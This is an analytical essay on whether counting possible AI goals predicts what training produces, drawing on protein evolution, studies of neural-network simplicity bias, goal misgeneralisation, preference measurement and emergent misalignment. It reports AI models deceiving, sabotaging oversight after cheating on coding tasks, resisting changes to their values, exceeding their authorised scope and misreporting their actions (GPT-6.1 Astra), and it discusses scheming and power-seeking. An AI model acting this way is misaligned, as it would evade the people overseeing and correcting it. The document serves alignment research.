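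Protein engineers rely on such connections. As *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* explains, a chain of 300 amino acids has about 10^390 possible sequences, far too many to test. Engineers usually start with a protein that already does the job weakly and search similar sequences for a better one.

### What mutation tends to produce

Selection can act only on the variants that mutation supplies, and mutation doesn't supply every form equally often. In 2022 Iain Johnston and colleagues studied clusters of proteins, folded RNA molecules and a model of how genes control each other. In all three, random genetic changes were far more likely to produce simple and symmetric forms than complicated ones. They argue that simple forms take less genetic information to specify, so many more gene sequences produce them.

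How often mutation produces a form can matter more than how useful the form is. Suppose one mutation in a thousand produces form A, which gives a 1% advantage, and one in a billion produces form B, which gives 2%. In a large population, the chance that a new mutation with a small advantage spreads is roughly twice that advantage. B is therefore about twice as likely as A to spread once it appears, but A appears a million times as often, so mutations that produce A and then spread are about 500,000 times as common.

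In biology, the number of gene sequences that produce a form helps to predict how often the form appears, because mutation changes sequences, but the number of conceivable forms doesn't help. Counting a neural network's parameter settings differs in the same way from counting the goals it might have, though only experiments can show whether training is similarly biased toward goals that many settings produce.

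If a supposedly improbable result keeps turning up, something about the process probably favours it. Complex eyes appeared separately in squid, vertebrates and arthropods. This troubled Salisbury, who already found it hard to explain a single such eye by luck.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Gyges argues that the case for AI doom repeats the creationists' mistake. Creationists count the possible proteins, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution couldn't have found the ones that do. Gyges thinks MIRI reasons the same way about minds that don't kill everyone. Gyges would rather ask which minds developers can reach from the systems they have, and whether they know enough to choose a good path.

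The comparison fairly answers anyone who thinks acceptable minds are out of reach simply because they are so rare in mind space. Evolution and Dawkins's program both found extremely rare targets. But we already knew that working proteins exist, so any calculation that made them practically impossible had to contain a mistake. Maynard Smith also relied on this knowledge when he assumed that evolution had happened and worked out what protein space must be like. We don't yet have a superintelligence with acceptable goals from which to argue in the same way.

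The creationist expects the search to fail, whereas the pessimist about AI expects it to succeed at producing very capable machines and worries about what else those machines will be like. Evolution didn't have to produce β-lactamase or any other particular protein, since anything that helped an organism reproduce would do. People who want an AI with acceptable goals need a particular kind of result, and selection will lead there only if they can make it favour that result. Dawkins's program found its target sentence because he had put it there, and the program would have found any other target of the same length just as quickly.

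Now suppose the program compares only the first 22 characters with the target. It soon reaches "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A", but the last six characters never affect the score. If they stay random, the chance that they spell WEASEL is about 1 in 387 million. Rarity matters again for the characters that selection ignores, but the relevant number is now the number of possible six-character endings, not the 10^40 possible strings.

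The chance also depends on how the program fills the gap. If it picked at random from the three animals Hamlet mentions in that scene, a camel, a weasel and a whale, the chance would be one in three. Something similar could happen with AI, because human writing makes some goals much more likely than others even where training doesn't check them. How large the unchecked part is and what tends to fill it depend on training, so we can't work them out from the size of mind space.

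The 2026 LessWrong post uses the example of legs to make a more limited point than Gyges does. Legs are rare among possible animals as intelligent as a mouse, but they are easy to select for. The post doesn't conclude that safe AI will be just as easy, and says we don't really know how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

Legs help an animal find food and escape from predators on land, so selection favours them without anyone intending it. Dolphins are far more intelligent than mice but have no legs. Their ancestors moved into the water, where flippers were more useful. Training will produce acceptable goals as easily as evolution produced legs if those goals help an AI do well in training, or come with something that does.

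Developers can study each system before they build the next, so Gyges thinks things will go very wrong only if researchers badly misjudge how big a step they have taken or how well they understand their current system. That is a reasonable hope for faults that show up in tests. But an AI with the wrong goal might work very well and pass those tests, whereas selection removes a bad protein because it doesn't work.

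## Which solutions neural network training favours

Mutation produces some biological forms far more often than others because more gene sequences give rise to those forms. Neural network training has a similar bias, which researchers can measure by training a network many times from different random starting weights and counting how often each result appears.

### From weights to functions

A network's weights determine its function, meaning the output it gives for every input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this link the *parameter-function map*. Many settings of the weights can give the same function, so picking weights at random is very different from picking functions at random.

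A tiny network shows the difference. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds a third number. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are 16 possible functions, since each of the four input pairs could lead to either output.

| Function | Settings that produce it |
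|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 others | 1 |
| Each of the remaining 3 | 0 |

The two constant functions make up an eighth of the functions but get 59% of the settings.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with a larger network that took seven inputs of 0 or 1 and had two layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times. Some functions turned up again and again, whereas if all had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fitted a rule in which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the second most common has half that probability, the third most common a third, and so on. If the rule also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the probabilities span 39 orders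 of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple. The researchers measured complexity by writing each function's 128 outputs as a string and applying a file-compression method that gives low scores to strings with repeated patterns. The theory behind the experiment gives each function's probability an upper limit that falls exponentially as the function gets more complex, much as weights do in the universal prior. It implies that if such a map makes some outputs far more likely than others, those outputs will be simple, but it doesn't prove that every such map is biased.

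Sampling first showed which functions were likely, and several ordinary measures of simplicity, including the length of the shortest logical formula, then matched the results. This partly answers the worry that "simple" might just mean "likely". The measures didn't agree perfectly, though, and it is still unclear which of them best captures the patterns in real data.

### How strong the bias has to be

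A preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee a simple result, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each function, every level of complexity is equally likely overall. If it reduces that probability by only 30%, functions with 20 more bits of complexity are together more than 800 times as likely as the simpler ones, even though each of them is much less likely than any of the simpler ones.

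In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the bias. In one type of network, the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training inputs, and a learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the rest.

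The networks learned simple target functions well when their starting weights had a narrow spread, but made many more mistakes when the spread was eight times as wide. Even with the wider spread, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were numerous enough to outweigh them. Networks with either spread did badly when the target was complex.

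This supports counting arguments, because even an enormous preference for one kind of solution may be outweighed if there are enough solutions of other kinds.

### Whether training keeps the bias

The bias would be of little use for predicting trained networks if training replaced it with another. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of finding networks that fit the training data. The first is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the common form of gradient descent that calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. The second is to set the weights at random, over and over, and keep only the networks that happen to fit the data, which is conditioning in the sense used earlier.

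In their main experiment, the researchers trained a million networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They stopped training each network when it got all 10,000 training images right, then recorded its answers on 100 other images. Guessing weights at random would never find a network that fits 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process to estimate the answers such networks would give. A Gaussian process is a mathematical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

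There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even. More than half of these get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. Yet the trained networks mislabelled 1.9% of the images on average, compared with an estimated 1.6% for random sampling. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results under each method. The researchers found similar agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and measurements of the upper atmosphere, and for several variants of SGD.

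They concluded that the parameter-function map mostly determines which solutions training favours, and that the training method makes smaller differences. But they estimated the random-sampling half of the comparison for infinitely wide networks, and later researchers have doubted that the estimate applies to practical ones.

### Guessing until a network fits

A more direct test is to find networks without using gradients. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With very small training sets, networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by SGD. The explanation they favoured, the *volume hypothesis*, is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a far larger volume of weight space than those that generalise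 badly.

The training sets have to be small because guessing is slow. If each of 16 examples belongs to one of two classes, a random labelling gets them all right once in 65,536 tries on average. With 32 examples, it takes about four billion tries.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD got 83.6% of new images right and guessing got 82.8%. But those weights were unusually large, which made SGD almost stop adjusting the network once the network fitted the training images. With standard starting weights, SGD got 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change this kind of network's classifications. Making the networks wider also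 helped SGD but not guessing. SGD therefore had a useful bias of its own, at least on these tiny training sets.

Other experiments suggested the opposite. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that, for a small network, typical parameter settings that fitted the data did much better on new examples than those found by training. In a 2026 follow-up, Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and got similar results for many networks, though in one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

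Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so that the number of settings is finite, and a method from physics that estimates how many settings reach each level of accuracy without checking them all. The method takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. These are their results for one network on handwritten digits, where a random guess is right 10% of the time:

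| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap generally shrank with more data across three networks and two sets of images, which supports their explanation. But it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points at 600 images, and some shrinking is expected as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table, the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothes, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These results don't show that the difference would vanish with millions of examples, and this would be hard to check with the same method, since one of the runs with 600 images took 645 hours.

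Theory can deal with larger networks. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a learner that picks with equal probability from all the weight settings within fixed limits that fit the data. They prove that it generalises if a much smaller network could also have explained the data. A large network can imitate a small one in a vast number of ways, because many of its weights can then vary with little effect. Settings that merely fit the training examples leave the weights less freedom to vary, so once there are enough examples, they take up less of the space of possible weights.

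Suppose the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and there are *n* examples. The error rate is then at most *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, and three layers of ten units would have been enough, *wdWD* is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. Madhow and Wang also show that learning still works when some of the training labels are wrong.

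This is a precise version of one reply to the parallel between scheming and overfitting, which is that people should count settings of the weights rather than functions. How guessing behaves also depends on the kind of network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) found a difference between wide and deep networks in matrix factorisation, a simplified model.

### Bad solutions near good ones

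Training avoids bad solutions even when there are some nearby, as Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by "poisoning" the training. They rewarded a network for getting its training examples right and also for getting a separate set of examples wrong. On a simple task, they started this poisoned training from many points along the path that ordinary training had taken, and found a bad solution close to every one. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both got every training image right, but the ordinary network got 97.1% of new images right and the poisoned one got 28.2%.

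Huang and colleagues then measured how far they could move from each solution, in random directions, before the network stopped fitting its training data. The region around a good solution had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the region around a bad one. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large because the space has so many dimensions. For example, a network they used on another set of images had 269,722 weights. In a space with that many dimensions, a region 9% wider in every direction has more than 10^10,000 times the volume.

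But a huge number of small regions can have more total volume than one large region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes the related point that the volume hypothesis doesn't require each region to be large if there are many of them. To work out how likely training is to end in a bad solution, we would therefore need to know how many bad regions there are and how big each one is.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) improved the method and applied it to a language model in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimated the chance that random starting weights would land in the region around a trained network's weights where the network behaves almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

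This number is far smaller than most of those in arguments that human-like values are rare, yet training did produce Pythia 31M. The outcome of training could depend on how this share of the space compares with the shares of other solutions that fit the data equally well. The estimate covers only one region, and parameter settings far from it might behave the same way. Scherlis and Belrose also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

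Scherlis and Belrose did make such a comparison for two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and one poisoned. The poisoned one ended up in a smaller region. The difference appeared even when they used only training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This is encouraging for telling apart two AIs that behave equally well in training, and the researchers hope that such estimates could eventually help to detect scheming. So far they have tested the method on a network deliberately trained to fail at recognising images, which may not resemble a schemer.

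They think the strongest version of the volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks. In that version, training is exactly equivalent to sampling solutions at random, weighted by how well they fit. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a particular region is roughly proportional to the region's volume, even though training doesn't sample fairly within each region.

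### Larger language models

The networks in most of these experiments are tiny compared with the ones behind chatbots, which use an architecture called the *transformer*. Nobody has repeated the comparison between training and random sampling on a large language model. Researchers have instead looked for signs of the same preference for simplicity.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) surveys studies in which transformers learned simple functions before complicated ones and were more strongly biased towards simplicity than an older kind of language network. In one study, transformers that had to handle longer inputs than they had trained on learned the shortest program in RASP, a small programming language, that fitted their training data. In another, large language models tended to rely on shortcuts in simple reasoning tasks.

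Shortcuts show that a simple solution can be wrong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites research showing that transformers are so strongly biased towards simple solutions that they fail to learn the right rule from some specially constructed noisy data. The game-playing AI that learned to go right instead of looking for the coin had also found a simple rule that fitted its training.

The meaning of "simple" is also less clear for these models. A common measure is how much a model's output changes when someone changes one word, or part of a word, in the input. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that this measure doesn't fully explain the behaviour of real language models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, whose outputs often depend on only a small part of the input. The paper proposes a different measure.

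Some biases are unrelated to simplicity. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that untrained transformers already prefer some words or parts of words to others by large factors. These preferences depend on the random starting weights, so two models with the same design and training can begin with different ones. The preferences are strong enough that the researchers could use them to tell such models apart.

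### What it would take to measure goals

The architecture, starting distribution and training method together determine the probability that training produces each function. People who argue about AI goals could in principle use these probabilities as a weighting instead of relying on the principle of indifference, but nobody has measured the total probability of any kind of goal.

The existing methods would have trouble telling a competent schemer from an honest AI. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. That criterion would put the two AIs in the same group, unless the tests included something like a convincing opportunity to seize power.

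Madhow and Wang's theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees good performance only on new examples from the same source as the training data, and does not constrain what the network does in situations that are rare or absent in that data.

It is also unclear whether a preference for simplicity would favour schemers. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard for a deep network if it works like a collection of shallower ones. This is a reasonable point about a single pass through a network, but it has less force for AIs that write out their reasoning, since each written step can build on the one before.

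The later stages of a language model's training start from a network that has already learned from human writing, not from random weights. A goal that is rare among all possible settings of the weights might be common among the settings close to that network's.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of the possible starting weights leads to a given behaviour after training, instead of measuring the region around a finished network. This would better show which solutions training favours, because the share would be almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. Researchers would still have to recognise which behaviours reveal a goal.

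## The goals and values that trained AI systems have turned out to have

Nobody can yet calculate how likely training is to produce a given goal. But researchers can test a trained system in situations where the intended goal and other goals that fit its training would lead to different behaviour. If training selected arbitrarily from all the goals that fit, the systems' mistakes should look arbitrary too.

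### Going right instead of getting the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the game-playing AI that learned to go right. In the game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In training, the coin was always by the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the AI generally still ran to the end of the level.

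This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. If the AI had simply died or got stuck, it would only have shown a lack of skill.

In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the AI still got the coin in 59.13% of levels. But a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, just by running into it on the way.

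Like "move right", "head for the wall" was a wrong goal that fitted the AI's training. Langosco and colleagues tested for it by letting the AI pass through the wall. The AI kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest scores just before the wall. No single goal explained everything inside even this simple AI, which somewhat supports the view that "goal" is a convenient summary of many learned habits.

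Other games produced similar mistakes:

| In training | In the test | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line to reach | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Points for opening chests with keys, and twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

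Each of these goals was closely correlated with the reward during training, so none is a random pick from the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues expect such substitutes to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they are simpler or because the AI gets feedback on them more often. For example, an AI finds a key more often than it opens a chest.

The experiments don't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers designed the games to include an easy substitute for the intended goal. A system this simple also couldn't scheme, as Byrnes objected.

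The mistake was also easy to correct, which is why Davis cited it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made a big difference, and more randomness helped further. The 2023 repeat used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000. The AI could have learned to look for the coin in levels like those and run right everywhere else, but such a rule seems more complicated than "get the coin".

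Another participant in the debate replied that under any reasonable weighting of what networks learn, the bad ways to generalise still vastly outweigh the good ones. Davis answered that chatbots can follow instructions in other languages after learning to follow them in English. This is a strong objection to the general claim that training never produces what developers want, but it doesn't show which goals will generalise as intended, as instruction-following did, and which won't, as in the coin example.

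The amount of variety needed also differs. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the coin experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to teach the AI to find them anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues' AI kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Developers also have to know what to vary, and putting a real opportunity to seize power in 2% of an AI's training would be much harder than moving a coin.

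### Measuring what language models prefer

Language models can answer questions about a much wider range of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot", and another was that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to choose whichever came first.

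They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average score *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the higher-scoring outcome about 84% of the time. The better the scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

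Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

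More capable models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had made them. This would be surprising if each model's goals were drawn independently from a vast space. Mazeika and colleagues measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, where two unrelated lists of 500 scores would typically fall within about 0.05 of zero. They suspect that the models converge because much of their training text is the same.

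AI models can converge on similar values without converging on people's values. If the same data and methods bias every model in the same direction, the models will agree with each other and all be wrong.

The models had some preferences that few people would want an AI to have. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, although the researchers say this doesn't show that they actively resist such changes. But most larger models were strongly averse to gaining power by coercion.

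### Problems with the method

The exchange rates depend on a further step. For each kind of life, the researchers fitted a curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives and *U* is the model's score for them. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. Suppose that difference is 0.5. With *a* = 1, one life from the favoured country is worth about 1.6 from the other. With *a* = 0.2, it is worth about 12. So a shocking ratio can come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight one in a model that barely responds to the number of lives.

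The format of the questions could also create apparent preferences. A model that values all lives equally cannot give that answer when its only options are "A" and "B". Swapping the order of the options cancels out a habit of choosing the first one, but a faint association between a country and something pleasant could still make the model choose that country every time it otherwise values the options equally.

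Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on models' stated preferences rather than their actions. They note that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, and they treat the pattern across many choices as its underlying values. But the denial is also behaviour, and if the model were deciding where to send ambulances, its decisions might match the pattern, the denial or neither.

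These objections cast more doubt on the particular exchange rates than on the finding that models' preferences are orderly and similar, because faulty questions are unlikely to push many different models towards the same coherent ranking. The ranking might still belong to a character that the models have learned to play when they answer questionnaires.

If we take the results at face value, language models are in a recognisably human part of mind space, but not clearly in the target region. Favouring some nationalities, or oneself, is a human failing. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can change a model's preferences. They retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations.

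### Why a little bad training can have broad effects

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects didn't have this effect.

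According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect also appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. It differs from a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, because an affected model may still refuse such requests when they are direct.

Emergent misalignment helps test whether counting the possible outcomes predicts what training produces, because narrow and broad bad behaviour both fit the same training. Suppose a model can behave well or badly in each of ten subjects, and fine-tuning makes it behave badly in one. Its behaviour in the other nine can combine in 2^9 = 512 ways, all of which fit the new training. If these were equally likely, the model would have a 1 in 512 chance of behaving badly in all ten subjects, and the same chance of staying good in the other nine. In practice, the bad behaviour spreads to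 many subjects at once, though unevenly, as if a shared factor partly controlled all of them.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach, more efficient and more stable. In this respect it may resemble the large regions of weight space that training seems to favour. A narrow solution is still possible, since Soligo and colleagues also investigated adding a penalty to the training to avoid the broad effect.

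Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. Any version that behaved much better than another elsewhere also fitted the bad advice less well. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods might do better.

Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave bad advice high scores. Scores carry far less information than written examples, but the models still became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

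They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate features, and found evidence of such a representation. They identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

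This resembles the earlier argument that it takes little further information to specify human values to a model that has already learned a great deal about people. Similarly, a network trained on a great deal of text about villains needs very little further information to act like one.

Another possible explanation, that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, can't account for all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas before the fine-tuning, but became broadly misaligned only afterwards. Forgetting may still contribute, since Zhang and colleagues got some misalignment even by fine-tuning on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions, although the least popular answers caused more.

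Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 200 good examples was also enough to suppress the misalignment. Training a model on narrow examples of good behaviour may likewise make it behave well more broadly, which is called "emergent alignment" in Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans.

This means that values can come in bundles, so twenty separate coin tosses are a poor model of them. Bundling makes it easier to get many values right together, but it also makes the sign error, in which an AI pursues the opposite of what people want, less far-fetched. "Harm people" uses nearly all the same concepts as "help people", so a model that behaves like a villain is very close to human values in one sense, even though it is about as far from the target region as it could be.

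### Human text and other pressures

One interpretation of these results is that learning from human writing gives a model values close to human ones, so developers have little left to change. Barnett and colleagues' claim that chatbots' failures look human fits this interpretation, as does the toxic character, which seems to come from text about people.

Karpathy's *The space of minds* emphasises the pressures that shape a mind after it has learned to imitate. He describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in the large space of possible minds. Animals evolved to survive in a dangerous physical world and to deal with friends and rivals. Language models first learn to imitate text, then to earn rewards on set tasks, and companies increasingly select them for attracting users. Karpathy thinks this training and selection give the models an urge to work out what a task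 rewards, and a craving for approval that leads to flattery.

On this interpretation, a model's humanlike speech may be little evidence of what drives it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, since developers trained it to sound friendly. But Karpathy doesn't treat models as wholly alien. He says they are still rooted in animal intelligence through the human writing they are trained on.

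To tell the two interpretations apart, it is more informative to look at how faults change with training than to ask whether they are "human". Flattery, for example, is a human habit, but it is also what we should expect from a system that learns from users' approval. Training on bad advice produced something like a character from human writing. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight. That pattern is closer to what Karpathy describes, because the misbehaviour stayed closer to the way the models had earned their rewards.

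So each interpretation may be right about different faults. If so, human text matters most for behaviour that later training doesn't change, and its influence could shrink as developers do more training on tasks. There would then be less reason to hope that human writing will fill any gaps in what training checks.

Some faults are hard to assign to either source. Qureshi describes research by Evans on "value leakage", in which a model's apparent loyalties affect answers that ought to be objective. When people asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI didn't have this effect. A human employee might show the same bias, but a system might also pick it up from its developer's training.

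### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than previous models, and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

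These faults are much closer to "move right" than to counting sand. A model that exceeds its authority in order to finish a job is pursuing something that usually coincides with what its developers want. The mistake can still do harm. Jackson calls the combination of deception and overreach potentially dangerous, and it would be more dangerous in a model with more power.

The case also complicates Barnett and colleagues' account of steady improvement from one version to the next, because a newer model was worse than an older one in ways its developers cared about. The developers noticed the problem before release, which is how trial and error is supposed to work, but the case doesn't show how many faults their tests missed.

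### What today's systems can't show

A wrong goal can stay hidden until an AI has enough resources to pursue it. In the game with keys and chests, collecting every key was a good strategy while keys were scarce. The mistake appeared only when there were more keys than the AI could use. An AI that seeks money or computing power for its tasks might similarly look well behaved while it can get only a little of either.

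Weaker systems can also fail so clumsily that no one can tell what they were aiming for. Langosco and colleagues could identify a wrong goal only because their AI was good enough at the game to pursue it. So a lack of clear examples of wrong goals in less capable systems doesn't show that more capable ones will have the right goals.

Trends across models are little help in predicting how safe a superintelligence would be when the trends point in different directions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to coercion, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to changes in their values. Extending the first trend suggests a much safer superintelligence than extending the second, and the measurements don't show whether either will continue.

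In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of its training runs. It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

Even without such surprises, today's AIs may not behave well enough. Qureshi reports that Evans considers their alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AIs that people trust with much higher-stakes decisions. Suppose an AI has a million independent opportunities to do something disastrous and takes none of them. We can be 95% confident that it would take fewer than about three in a million. If a later system with the same tendencies had a billion such opportunities, that limit would still allow about 3,000 disasters. The calculation also assumes that the new opportunities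 resemble the old ones. If an AI has never been able to seize power, its record doesn't include any opportunities of that kind.
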